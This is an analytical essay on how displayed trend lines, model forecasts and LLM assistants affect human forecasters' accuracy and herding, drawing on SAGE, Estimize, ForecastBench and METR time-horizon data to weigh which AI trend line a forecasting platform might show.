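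Machine forecasts were more clearly useful when few people had answered a question. Benjamin and colleagues simulated this by removing randomly chosen forecasters from the data, and the aggregate forecast lost less accuracy when it included the models' forecasts. A tournament with hundreds of questions and a few dozen forecasters might therefore gain more from machine forecasts than a popular site would, but this result is about adding them to the aggregate, not showing them to people.

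### Training and bad data

The largest effect in the 2019 trial came from a lesson of about 30 minutes. In their second active week, randomly chosen forecasters went through a cartoon story that taught them to reason about probabilities, briefly explained how each model worked, and discussed how to avoid trusting models too much or too little. The others read popular articles about forecasting that contained no tips. Benjamin and colleagues found that the trained group was more accurate afterwards (*d* = 0.56) but had not been more accurate beforehand. People who saw an animated version of the lesson did better than those who saw a static one.

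It isn't clear how much of this came from learning to use models. The same lesson taught probabilistic reasoning, which also helps on questions with no model, and most of the questions had none. Still, a tournament could easily explain what its trend line is and how such lines go wrong, and the trial gives more reason to expect a benefit from that explanation than from the line alone.

Teaching people to use statistical models does little good if the data are wrong. Benjamin and colleagues concluded that bad data caused most of the poor model forecasts, and that choosing an adequate model was easier than getting the data right. Some sources revised their historical figures when they published new ones. For other questions, the team had to count events in a database, and technical faults produced inaccurate totals that were hard to notice without rebuilding the series by hand. The team had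 tried to cover as many questions as possible, but in hindsight would have preferred to cover fewer and check them more carefully.

Beger and Ward give an example from 2018, a question about how much crude oil Iraq would produce in May. The official figures were in monthly reports that a computer could not easily read, so the team used another source, and the chart put Iraq's production in the wrong answer category. Volunteers who saw the chart and the model's forecast had an average Brier score of 0.45, while those who saw neither scored 0.11. But volunteers who saw only the incorrect chart scored 0.07, the best result of any group. The first group made 21 forecasts and the others made five each, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

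The AI Digest survey had the same problem with FrontierMath, so someone has to check which data series a question will use before fitting a trend to it.

### Language-model assistants

Since 2023, researchers have also tested letting forecasters consult a language model. For *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Schoenegger, Park and colleagues recruited people through Prolific, a site for paid research volunteers, and analysed the answers of 991 participants. In November 2023, the participants predicted six quantities for December, including a stock index, the number of migrants reaching Europe by sea, and the number of commercial flights worldwide on 31 December.

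Participants had to exchange at least one message with a chatbot and could then use it as much as they liked. One group had GPT-4 Turbo, at the time one of OpenAI's best models, told to reason like a superforecaster. A second group had the same model, told to be overconfident and to neglect base rates, the frequencies of similar events in the past. The control group had an older, weaker model that the researchers had told not to make forecasts. None of the chatbots could search the internet.

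The table gives the errors in units of the control group's spread on each question. The Bitcoin question was about the network's hash rate, a measure of computing power. Many participants seem to have confused the hash rate with the price of a bitcoin.

| Average error | Control | Superforecaster assistant | Deliberately poor assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, all six questions | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
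| Individuals, without the Bitcoin question | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Median forecast, all six questions | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Median forecast, without the Bitcoin question | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

Across all six questions, the two assistants reduced individual errors by 24% and 28%, with no significant difference between them. The poor assistant helped as much as the good one, which is strange because its own forecasts were worse on every question. When the researchers asked the assistants directly, the poor one overestimated the number of migrants by 471% and the good one by 20%.

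The Bitcoin question accounts for part of this. The true answer was very large, and people with the poor assistant did better on it because they entered much higher figures. Without that question, the reductions were 41% for the good assistant and 29% for the poor one. This ordering is more believable, but Schoenegger and colleagues decided to remove the question only after seeing the results, and they treat the comparison as exploratory.

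The poor assistant still helped individuals. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that discussing a forecast with a capable model makes people think harder, whatever number it proposes. Another possibility is that many people in the control group had no idea of the right order of magnitude. An estimate 46% too high, like the poor assistant's, helps someone who doesn't know whether the world has ten thousand or a million flights a day. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that the experiment does not isolate the mechanism behind the gain.

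If people gained mainly from learning the rough size of the answer, showing them the latest value would give them most of the benefit without a trend line or any other forecast.

With the Bitcoin question removed, the poor assistant nearly doubled the error of the median forecast, from 0.15 to 0.28, even though it made the average individual more accurate. Individual errors in the control group were large, but many of them cancelled out in the median. The poor assistant reduced the wild guesses but apparently replaced them with errors that people shared. With all six questions included, the poor assistant improved the median, so Schoenegger and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about crowds.

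Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, reports a pilot in which 77 people, working in teams of three, forecast questions from the prediction market Polymarket, some with a language model and some without. On a Brier scale from 0 to 100, where lower is better and always answering 50% scores 25, people without a model averaged 14.7. Ming watched how the others worked and then sorted them into three types. The 24 who mostly adopted the model's answer scored 10.4, and the nine who reasoned back and forth with it scored 3.8, close to the market's 3.5. Another nine used it to check a guess they had already made, and scored 31.7.

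The last figure is weak evidence for showing people a forecast before they form their own view, because nobody assigned people to these styles and the nine who did badly may have been poor forecasters for other reasons. The 42 people with a language model averaged about 13.6 overall, only slightly better than the 14.7 of people without one. Ming presents the study as preliminary and is preparing a larger replication.

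The models in these experiments were also weaker than those a platform could offer now. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the best AI systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on a continuing test of forecasting. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters' forecasts were frozen and left out their normal discussion and updating. Professional forecasters also still beat the bots in Metaculus's January to April 2026 tournament. Even with these caveats, the advice people received in 2023 was much worse than they could get today, so the older experiments may understate how much a good displayed forecast can help.

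### What carries over to AI questions

The participants in these experiments differ from those in AI tournaments, which rely heavily on superforecasters and specialists. If the 2019 result for skilled forecasters is real, superforecasters and specialists should gain more than Mechanical Turk workers did. But the other studies don't support this. The volunteers in 2018 were more accurate than the paid workers (average Brier scores of 0.32 and 0.43) but showed no clear gain from models. Schoenegger and colleagues found that their assistants helped stronger and weaker forecasters equally, though they measured skill with only a few short questions.

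The time horizon is a bigger obstacle. The questions in the 2019 trial were open for 87 days on average and never for more than eight months, and Schoenegger's participants looked about five weeks ahead. Many AI questions ask about a date several years away. Suppose one reading of a quantity's history implies that it doubles every six months, and another implies every nine months. After 87 days, the first gives growth by a factor of 1.39 and the second by 1.25, a difference of about 12%. After three years, the factors are 64 and 16. A trend line therefore has far more influence over a long-range AI forecast than it had in the trials, whether it makes the forecast more accurate or less.

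Most of the series in the trials also behaved differently from AI measures. Interest rates, oil prices and monthly counts of violent events go up and down, and a model's forecast for next month is often close to the present value. Someone looking at the chart could make nearly the same forecast without the model. A quantity that doubles several times before the question closes is easier to misjudge, so people may learn something from an AI trend line that they would not work out for themselves.

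The question format probably reduced the benefit too. Forecasters in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition chose from a few ranges, which the organisers based on historical values, according to Huang and colleagues. Even people who saw no chart could infer the normal range from the options. AI questions that ask for a number without offering ranges don't provide that hint. For those questions, Schoenegger's experiment, in which participants could type any number, is a closer match than SAGE.

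The trials also tested a somewhat different benefit from the one people hope for on AI questions. Benjamin and colleagues found that combining people with models helped mainly by protecting against the worst errors. People want AI trend lines to correct a bias that the whole group shares, which could improve forecasts by much more than 6%. Trend lines could also create a shared bias where there was none. A trial with questions on dozens of unrelated subjects is poorly suited to detecting either effect.

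No randomised trial has tested trend lines on AI questions. The closest evidence is one question in Schoenegger's experiment, which asked how many AI papers researchers would post in December 2023 on arXiv, a public archive of scientific papers. The average error was 0.68 in the control group, 0.30 for people with the superforecaster assistant and 0.47 for people with the poor assistant.

Both assistants improved people's forecasts, even though their own answers were badly wrong. Asked directly, the better assistant gave a figure 55% too low, and the poor one gave more than four times the true number. The better assistant's training data ended in April 2023, which may be why it underestimated a number that had been growing quickly. Since even these assistants helped, the control group must have been guessing very poorly. A chart of monthly paper counts would probably have helped people more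 than either assistant did, but we can't tell from the experiment whether adding a fitted line to the chart would have helped further.

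## How far does a displayed prediction pull forecasters toward it and toward each other?

Forecasters who see a statistical prediction move only a small part of the way toward it. In the most direct measurement, they moved about a seventh of the way on average, and their forecasts ended up closer together. Whether this helps the crowd depends on how the prediction's error compares with the crowd's. The evidence comes from geopolitical forecasts, company earnings forecasts, and factual questions that students answered in a laboratory, not from AI questions.

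### How far SAGE forecasters moved

*Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* (Abeliuk, Benjamin and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment with unpaid volunteers on SAGE, apparently during the 2018 season that Beger and Ward also analysed. The researchers randomly assigned each volunteer to one of two versions of the question page. Both had a chart of past data, and one also showed the ARIMA model's forecast as a line with a shaded 95% interval. Comparing the two groups therefore shows the effect of adding a fitted line to a chart, and an AI tournament has to decide whether to add one.

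They described each person's answer with an equation:

final forecast = *a* × own view + (1 − *a*) × model

Here *a* is the own-view weight, which is 1 for a forecaster who ignores the model and 0 for one who copies it. If *a* is 0.86, someone who privately thinks an event is 40% likely and sees a model forecast of 70% will answer 44.2% (0.86 × 40 + 0.14 × 70).

The researchers didn't collect volunteers' forecasts before showing them the model, so they had to infer what those forecasts would have been. They assumed that, without the model, the group that saw it would have made the same distribution of forecasts as the group that saw only the chart. Under the equation, seeing the model should then move the group's average forecast a fraction 1 − *a* of the way toward the model's and multiply the variance of the group's forecasts by *a*². For each question and time window, the researchers estimated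 *a* by finding the value that best fit the observed forecasts.

The average *a* was 0.86, and many values were close to 1, which means people often barely used the model. The variance was 0.073 in the group without the model and 0.052 in the group with it, which is 29% lower. The equation with *a* = 0.86 predicts a 26% reduction.

An average of 0.86 could also result from one person in seven copying the model and everyone else ignoring it. That would have moved the group's average just as far but cut the variance by 14% at most. The variance fell by more than that, which suggests that many people each moved a little. This isn't an independent check, though, because the researchers estimated *a* from the spread of forecasts as well as the average.

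The method's weakest part is that it uses one group to stand in for the private views of another. Beger and Ward's volunteer groups seem to have differed in ability from the start. If the groups would have disagreed anyway, some of that disagreement ends up in the estimate of *a*. Abeliuk and colleagues partly allowed for this by measuring each person's skill on 126 separate questions that had no chart or model, and estimating the private views of the more and less skilled halves separately.

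A displayed forecast can do harm, as in one example where forecasters predicted the exchange rate between the South Korean won and the dollar on 29 June 2018. Early on, people who could see a model's forecast and people who couldn't made similar predictions. Over time, those without the model moved toward the correct answer, while those with it stayed closer to the model's forecast.

If the average of 0.86 held on AI questions, a trend line would do little to correct underprediction. In the AI Digest survey, for example, the median forecast for Cybench was 62%, and the actual result was 82%. Showing forecasters a perfect prediction of 82% would have raised the median to only about 65%.

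### When forecasters trusted the model

Abeliuk and colleagues found that the more skilled half of the volunteers gave the model a baseline weight of 15.2%, against 6.8% for the less skilled half. The skilled forecasters also moved further toward the model on questions where it was more accurate than most people, while the less skilled hardly did so. The researchers can't tell whether spotting a good model makes someone accurate or whether accurate people are more engaged and notice more.

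People also gave the model more weight when it supported their view. The researchers counted a model as confirming if its forecast favoured the same outcome as the group's, with more confidence. If a group thinks an event is 70% likely, a model forecast of 80% is confirming and one of 60% is not. A confirming model lowered the own-view weight by about 0.06, and the effect was almost twice as large among less skilled forecasters.

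Abeliuk and colleagues conclude that confirmation bias was stronger than anchoring, because people mostly kept their own views and listened more to the model when it agreed with them. Anchoring would have kept them too close to the model's number whether or not it agreed. The researchers also tested anchoring by looking at questions on which forecasters disagreed widely, where they expected the model to have less influence. It had slightly more, but the result was not statistically significant.

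The researchers acknowledge limits to this comparison. A strong preference for models that agree with the forecaster could hide some anchoring. An own-view weight near 1 could also come from either confidence in one's own view or distrust of the model, and the data can't separate the two. Everything the researchers measured, including skill, agreement and the model's record, explained only about a sixth of the variation in *a*.

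Still, the pattern is a problem for the main argument for trend lines, because the lines are supposed to correct sceptics. Suppose a question asks whether the time horizon will pass 16 hours, and the displayed model gives a 60% chance. A forecaster who had thought 55% will feel supported and may go higher, but one who had thought 20% will tend to discount the model because it contradicts them.

People gave more weight to models that were further from the group's view, although earlier research on advice had found that people discount distant opinions. A line far above the crowd might have more influence than its novelty suggests. But these distances were between probabilities spread over a few answer options, which cannot be very far apart, while a trend line for AI spending can differ from a forecaster's guess by a factor of a thousand.

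### What the pull does to the crowd's error

The usual worry about a displayed number is that it makes forecasts less diverse. An identity connects diversity to accuracy exactly, if the crowd forecast is a plain average:

crowd's squared error = average individual squared error − variance of the forecasts

A crowd's squared error equals the average individual squared error minus the variance of the predictions. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, call this the diversity prediction theorem. If a displayed number reduces the variance and nothing else changes, the crowd's error rises. But the displayed number also changes the individual errors, so its net effect depends on both terms.

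Suppose four people forecast 30, 40, 50 and 60, which average 45. The page then shows a model forecast of 70, and each person moves toward it while keeping a weight of 0.86 on their own forecast. Their forecasts become 35.6, 44.2, 52.8 and 61.4, which average 48.5. The table gives the result for two possible true values.

| | Average individual squared error | Variance | Crowd's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
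| Truth is 60, before | 350 | 125 | 225 |
| Truth is 60, after | 224.7 | 92.45 | 132.25 |
| Truth is 45, before | 125 | 125 | 0 |
| Truth is 45, after | 104.7 | 92.45 | 12.25 |

In both cases, individual forecasts became more accurate on average and their variance fell by the same amount. When the truth was 60, the crowd's forecast improved because it moved up from 45 toward the model's 70. When the truth was 45, the crowd had already been right, so moving toward the model made its forecast worse.

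The crowd's new error follows a simple rule, if errors above the truth count as positive and errors below it as negative:

new crowd error = *a* × old crowd error + (1 − *a*) × model's error

If the truth is 60, the crowd's new error is 0.86 × (−15) + 0.14 × 10, or −11.5, and its square is 132.25. The variance of the forecasts doesn't enter this calculation. If the page had displayed 45, the crowd's own average, the forecasts would still have bunched together. The average individual squared error would have fallen by exactly as much as the variance, and the crowd's error would not have changed. Lost diversity therefore hurts only when the model's error does not offset the crowd's.

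With *a* = 0.86, a displayed prediction makes a biased crowd less accurate only if the model errs in the same direction by more than the crowd does, or in the opposite direction by more than about 13 times as much. When forecasters guess too low on an AI question, a trend line that is too high will nearly always help a little. A line even lower than their guesses will hurt, as one fitted to the first MATH scores probably would have.

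The same arithmetic applies to probabilities, because the Brier score is also a squared distance, and to a median if everyone gives the model the same weight. For quantities that range over several orders of magnitude, it makes more sense to average the logarithms, and then even a small weight can matter. The old trend put the cost of the largest AI experiment at about $200 billion, while the superforecasters' median was $35 million. Giving that trend a 14% weight would have raised their forecast to about $118 million, almost twice Epoch AI's estimate for 2023.

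### When forecasters see each other's answers

Most research on herding has studied people who see other people's answers, not a model's. Lorenz and colleagues put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked them six factual questions, such as how many murders there were in Switzerland in 2006. Each student answered every question five times. Between rounds, they saw the group's average answer on some questions, everyone's answers on others, and nothing on the rest. They earned money in every round for accuracy, but not for agreeing with each other.

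When students could see other students' answers, the spread narrowed sharply but the group's collective error did not fall significantly. The true value also ended up nearer the edge of the range of answers, and students became more confident without becoming more accurate as a group. These last two effects matter to anyone who reads a narrow spread as a sign that forecasters know the answer. Forecasts may likewise bunch together on a question page with a trend line only because everyone has seen the line.

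Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014), in *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, ran a similar experiment with a more encouraging result. Undergraduates answered 16 questions, discussed each for 90 seconds in an online chat with a group of eight to ten people, and answered again. They could see each other's first estimates and confidence and explain their reasons. Their second estimates were significantly more accurate on 75% of the questions, while a comparison group that answered twice without talking did not improve on any. Estimates within the discussion groups also varied less after the chat on more than 80% of the questions.

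These results conflict less than they seem to. The 75% figure concerns the accuracy of individuals, while Lorenz and colleagues found no significant gain for the group as a whole. Both can happen at once, as in the worked example. The students in the second experiment also exchanged reasons, not just numbers. Gürçay and colleagues propose that people move toward the group's median by an amount that depends on their confidence. Someone who expects to beat six people in a group of ten, for example, would give their own estimate 60% of the weight and the median 40%. If people did only this, the median would hardly move, because those above it would stay above and those below it would stay below. To move the median much, the group would need new information, which an explanation can supply and a list of numbers may not.

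The best evidence from a working forecasting site comes from Estimize, where professional analysts, students and other users predict companies' quarterly earnings per share. Da and Huang (2019), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, used records of every page these users visited to separate forecasts made after viewing a page with the site's average forecast from forecasts made without viewing one. Users who had looked were more accurate, by about 0.7 cents a share. But across 2,127 earnings announcements, the average forecast of users who had not looked was more accurate than the average of those who had 59% of the time. When more users looked at the page, errors in early forecasts were also more likely to persist in later ones.

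Users who look at other people's forecasts may differ from those who don't, so Da and Huang also ran an experiment with Estimize in 2015. For randomly chosen stocks and users, the site hid the other forecasts and their average until the user had entered a forecast. Da and Huang paired each of these blind forecasts with one that another user had made on the normal page within 24 hours. The forecasts from the normal page had an 11% smaller standard deviation. Blind forecasts were individually less accurate, but their average was more accurate than the average from the normal page on 62 of 103 announcements. If the two averages were equally good, the blind one would win at least that often about 2% of the time.

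Blind users could revise their forecasts once the site showed them other users' forecasts. In the pilot, which covered 13 companies, the average of the original blind forecasts was more accurate than the average after revisions for ten companies, less accurate for two and equally accurate for one. Most of the differences were tiny. For Apple, the two averages missed by 7.44 and 7.45 cents a share. Revisions improved the forecast for Gilead, a drug company, by almost three cents, enough to offset all the small losses elsewhere. Across the 13 companies, the total error was $2.98 a share both before and after revisions. Hiding the crowd's forecast seems to help more often than it hurts, but the pilot results don't suggest a large benefit.

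Because of these results, Estimize began hiding other users' forecasts from everyone in November 2015. Da and Huang compared the same 1,641 stocks before and after the change. The site's average forecast was more accurate than the average Wall Street analyst forecast 57% of the time before the change and 64% of the time after it. Other things may also have changed, and the gain was smaller and not statistically significant for companies with more than 30 forecasts.

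### A model is not another forecaster

In the Estimize experiment, the blind page hid only other users' forecasts. It still showed a chart of past earnings and the average forecast of Wall Street analysts. Users with and without the blind page relied on the analysts' forecast to about the same extent. Da and Huang saw that forecast as a safeguard, since a user with no private information could fall back on it instead of guessing. The experiment therefore does not show that a platform should hide trend lines.

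When people move toward the crowd's average, they move toward information it already contains, so their own information counts for less and the people who answered first count for more. A model's forecast comes from outside the crowd, so Abeliuk and colleagues expected it to shift the average as well as narrow the spread. That is an advantage if the crowd shares an error, as it often seems to have done on AI questions. Abeliuk and colleagues also cite earlier research in which social influence helped groups more when the groups started further from the truth.

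Adding forecasters does not reduce a displayed model's influence on the average. If each person gives the model's forecast 14% of the weight, the effect is the same as adding about 16 forecasters who repeat its number for every 100 people on the question, or about 163 for 1,000 people. In the best aggregate from the 2019 trial, by contrast, Benjamin and colleagues counted the model as eight average forecasters on questions with a data series. The constant influence is a drawback because a large crowd has less need of a model to cancel its random errors.

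*The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people in total. It found that the effect of social influence depends on both how centralised the influence is and how people's first estimates are distributed, and that neither is enough to predict the effect alone. A default display is about as centralised as influence can get, since everyone sees the same number. Depending on people's first estimates, it may therefore help on one question and hurt on another, even if forecasters use it the same way each time.

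If a site shows both a trend line and the crowd's forecast, the pull toward the line and the pull toward the crowd build on each other. As an invented example, suppose every forecaster gives 46% of the weight to their own view, 14% to the trend line and 40% to the crowd's current average. That average already leans toward the line, so each new forecaster picks up some of the line's influence a second time. The average settles 23% of the way from the forecasters' private views to the line, instead of 14%. A platform that wants to show trend lines therefore has an extra reason to hide the crowd's forecast until people have answered.

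### Forecasters who stop listening

Forecasters can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a useful model. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey described this "algorithm aversion" in 2015 in people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes. Abeliuk and colleagues found a mild version on SAGE, where volunteers trusted the models less after they had performed poorly. A record that was worse by one standard deviation raised the weight volunteers gave their own view by only about 0.02.

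It isn't clear that the volunteers were wrong to do this. Laboratory studies of algorithm aversion usually involve an algorithm that beats people, but SAGE's models were only about as good as the forecasters, and in that case it is sensible to give less weight to a model with a poor record. Without a human adviser for comparison, we also can't tell whether the volunteers were harsher on the machine than they would have been on a person.

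The problem could be worse in an AI tournament. A trend line that is right on average will still miss badly on some questions, and the misses will be easy to see on a chart. Many AI questions also take years to resolve, so forecasters will have few results by which to judge the line, and one obvious early miss could strongly influence their opinion of it.

As a remedy, Abeliuk and colleagues recommend telling forecasters how well the model is likely to do on the question in front of them. In their simulations, trusting models according to their past records helped on questions with good models and hurt on questions with poor ones, and the two effects roughly balanced. The benefit therefore depends on knowing in advance which forecasts are good, and that is difficult. Near the end of the 2019 trial, Benjamin and colleagues had enough results to train a system to flag model forecasts likely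 to be worse than giving every answer the same probability. Given one such forecast and one better one, the system would identify the worse one about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### The incentive to copy

Even under a proper scoring rule, forecasters gain by relying on the displayed number if it is more accurate than their own guess. Da and Huang set out the standard rule for combining a private estimate with a public one, which is to weight each in proportion to its precision (one divided by the variance of its errors).

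Suppose each forecaster's own error is typically 20 points, the displayed model's is 10 points, and all of these errors are independent. Under the rule, each forecaster gives their own view a weight of only 20%. The next table shows the typical error (the root of the average squared error) when forecasters use this weight, when they use the average weight on SAGE, and when they ignore the model. The last column assumes that everyone's own view also shares a 15-point error in the same direction, which the forecasters don't know about.

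| Own-view weight | One forecaster | Average of 100 forecasters | Average of 100 who share a 15-point error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ignore the model) | 20 | 2.0 | 15.1 |
| 0.86 (average on SAGE) | 17.3 | 2.2 | 13.1 |
| 0.2 (best for the individual) | 8.9 | 8.0 | 8.6 |

If forecasters' errors are independent, giving the model the weight that is best for each person makes the crowd's error four times as large. The average of 100 people would have been excellent without the model, but relying on the model makes it not much better than the model alone. If the forecasters share a large error, the same weight is much better for the crowd than ignoring the model. People's reluctance to use models limits the effect in both cases. At the average weight on SAGE, the crowd loses almost nothing in the first case and gains little in the second. Da and Huang make a similar point about Estimize, where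 overconfident users can improve the average by giving too much weight to their private information.

Copying also saves effort, which matters on a panel with long surveys. *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity*, as its title indicates, links individual rewards to conformity that harms the group.

Prizes can discourage copying. Someone who repeats the displayed number will not finish far ahead of others who do the same, so a contest that pays only the best few encourages people to differ. Da and Huang note that this can also push people to exaggerate, and that such strategic behaviour is more likely when few people are competing. Estimize tries to reward information that others lack. It awards points for beating the Wall Street average, with disproportionately more for large successes and equally steep losses for bold forecasts that turn out wrong.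 The company keeps the exact formula secret so that users can't easily game it.

Entrants can score well on ForecastBench by copying a displayed price. Half of its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and entrants see the market's price as it stood ten days before their forecasts are due. In a forum post, *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculates that submitting that price unchanged would have scored 70.93 as of 11 August 2026, on an index where higher is better and always answering 50% scores 50. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no better than that.

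The benchmark's organisers also run their own AI models with and without the market price. The models' median score was 51.5 without it and 68.1 with it, so nearly all of their apparent skill on market questions came from the displayed price, and copying it exactly would have scored higher. The superforecasters' median was 4.67 points above the score from copying the price, though on only 57 questions. Superforecasters used the price too; one wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

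Some AI systems' forecasts were within half a percentage point of the market price on more than half of the questions. Dominus warns that this does not prove copying, since outside entrants don't publish what their systems saw and some may have looked up a newer price. A forecaster who studied the same news as the market could also reach the same number independently.

A trend line would be easier to beat than a market price, because it uses only past values, while a price also reflects current news and many people's judgment. But displaying either one would make a tournament's scores harder to interpret. A forecaster who repeats the trend line on every question could score respectably without contributing anything, and the organisers would need to score the line itself to see whether forecasters improved on it.

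## Which trend line would the platform show?

For many AI quantities, a platform could draw several reasonable trend lines that end far apart. METR, for example, has published several fits to the same time-horizon data, and an expert panel has forecast the same quantity.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures time horizons. METR estimates how long each of its software tasks takes a skilled person, mostly by paying specialists to do them. It then runs an AI model six times on each task and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to task length. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the curve gives the model those chances of success.

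### Three doubling times from one table

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. It then calculated that the 50% horizon had been doubling about every 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

The table applies these doubling times, and the ones METR got from its old tasks, to LEAP's question about the longest 80% horizon at the end of 2026. The survey opened on 20 April, 255 days before the end of the year, so for a doubling time of *d* days the forecast is the 1.5-hour baseline multiplied by 2^(255/*d*).

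| Fit starts in | Doubling time, new tasks | Forecast for end of 2026 | Doubling time, old tasks | Forecast for end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 89 days | 10.9 hours | 109 days | 7.6 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 5.8 hours | 165 days | 4.4 hours |
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.7 hours | 196 days | 3.7 hours |

The new tasks made the recent trend steeper because they lowered the estimates for older models (by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4) and raised them for newer ones (by 55% for GPT-5). METR did not retest models from before 2023, so both versions of the 2019 fit use the old estimates for those models.

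The Forecasting Research Institute reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours from the experts, 3.5 from the superforecasters and 3 from the public, all below the slowest line. Getting from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of the year takes a doubling time of about 216 days, which is longer than METR's average since 2019. Panelists who saw the 2019 line would have concluded that their forecasts were about right, but the 2024 line was more than three times as high.

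One weakness of this comparison is that the doubling times are for the 50% horizon, while LEAP asked about the 80% horizon. That probably matters little, since *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced the measure, found 80% horizons roughly five times shorter but growing at a similar rate.

The starting point is a bigger problem. The 1.5 hours is the record at the time, not the value of a fitted line on 20 April. A fitted line runs through the middle of the data, so the record may be well above it or, after a few months of little progress, below it. Starting from the record assumes that any luck in the latest measurement will last, but starting from the fitted value can produce a forecast below a score that some model has already reached, which would look absurd on a question about the record.

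On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which had an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. That was above the public's median forecast and close to the other two, with more than seven months of the year left. If the platform had restarted its lines from this value, the same three doubling times would have given 7.2, 10.9 and 19.6 hours. The new middle line would have ended at the same value as the old fastest line.

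A published horizon that doubles in 18 days is a sign of delays in publishing the data rather than progress at that speed. METR says that an evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, and that the time from starting a measurement to publishing it can be much longer. The latest published value on a platform therefore lags behind the state of AI on that day.

### What has happened since

The LEAP question covers the period to 31 December 2026, so it has no final answer yet. METR published its next large update on 20 November, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported evaluations of public models. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) says that task lengths are still doubling about every 3.6 months and that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, can finish tasks that take a person about a working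 week.

A doubling time of 3.6 months would have taken LEAP's baseline from 1.5 hours to about 7.5 hours by the end of the year. If the working-week figure refers to the 50% horizon, and the 80% horizon is still about a fifth as long, then the 80% horizon is now around eight hours. That is more than twice the panel's medians and falls between the 2023 and 2024 trend lines.

This is a rough estimate from a second-hand account. Faisal gives no success rate for the working week. The new set includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, whose human completion times are mostly estimates. LEAP's organisers may also have to decide whether a value from a new set of tasks can resolve a question they wrote about the old one.

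Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the original plot as showing a doubling every four months, but the original paper found a doubling every seven months. Forecasters may therefore have different lines in mind when they think of "the METR trend", and a platform that uses that label won't clear up the confusion.

### Arguments for one line over another

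Statistics alone can't settle where a fit should start. The 2019 fit covers the most years, but its early points come from models such as GPT-2, which developers built and trained very differently from today's. The 2024 fit covers models built with recent methods but has fewer points. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that only six data points supported METR's first suggestion that progress sped up in 2024, and treats the January update as confirmation.

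The same post predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027. Developers have been increasing their use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, and the post argues that this boost will fade once such training takes up a sizable share of their computation. On that view, the platform should draw a line that bends. If the doubling time had changed from 89 to 196 days halfway through LEAP's 255 days, the forecast would have been 6.4 hours. A bent line may be the most accurate, but someone has to choose the date of the bend, which can't be determined from past data.

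People who study these trends have revised their estimates of the slope within months. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), two forecasters cut their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months, one to 4 months and the other to 4.5. They cited METR's new tasks, the horizons of newly tested models and their own new analysis of the older data. Applied to LEAP's baseline, a doubling time of 5.5 months gives a horizon of 4.3 hours, 4.5 months gives 5.5 hours and 4 months gives 6.4 hours.

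Ajeya Cotra of METR had a similar experience with the forecasts for 2026 that she made in January. A month later, she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that the ones about software engineering already seemed much too conservative.

The platform also has to choose the shape of the curve. METR compared three shapes using models released up to March 2025 and found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which becomes infinite on a particular date. It rejects an S-shaped curve because the data have shown no slowdown, and without one, small differences in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling. An exponential is therefore a sensible default, but using one means assuming that no slowdown will begin before the question closes.

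A shaded band around the line would not represent these choices. METR's 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, which gives 4.5 to 7.8 hours on the LEAP question. The 2019 and 2024 fits give 3.7 and 10.9 hours, both outside that range. The band shows how much the estimate might change with a different set of tasks if the fit still starts in 2023. A forecaster could easily mistake it for the full range of reasonable extrapolations.

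### What a clean line hides

Each point on METR's chart is an estimate, and some are very uncertain. On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a technique that keeps a fitted curve from following noise in the data. The January doubling times predate that correction. Dror Poleg, who charts METR's later results file, gives doubling times of about 188 days for the whole period and 129 days since 2023, with data to April. The correction and the newly added models together therefore changed the two doubling times very little.

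Corrections matter more for a line that starts at the latest value. If a correction lowers that value by a fifth, it lowers the forecast for every later date by a fifth. Forecasters who answered before the correction would have seen the old forecast and probably would not learn that it had changed.

The shortage of long tasks is a harder problem. To locate a model's 50% horizon, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails as well as tasks it usually completes. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January set would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of these and used estimates for the rest. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less. Since May, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

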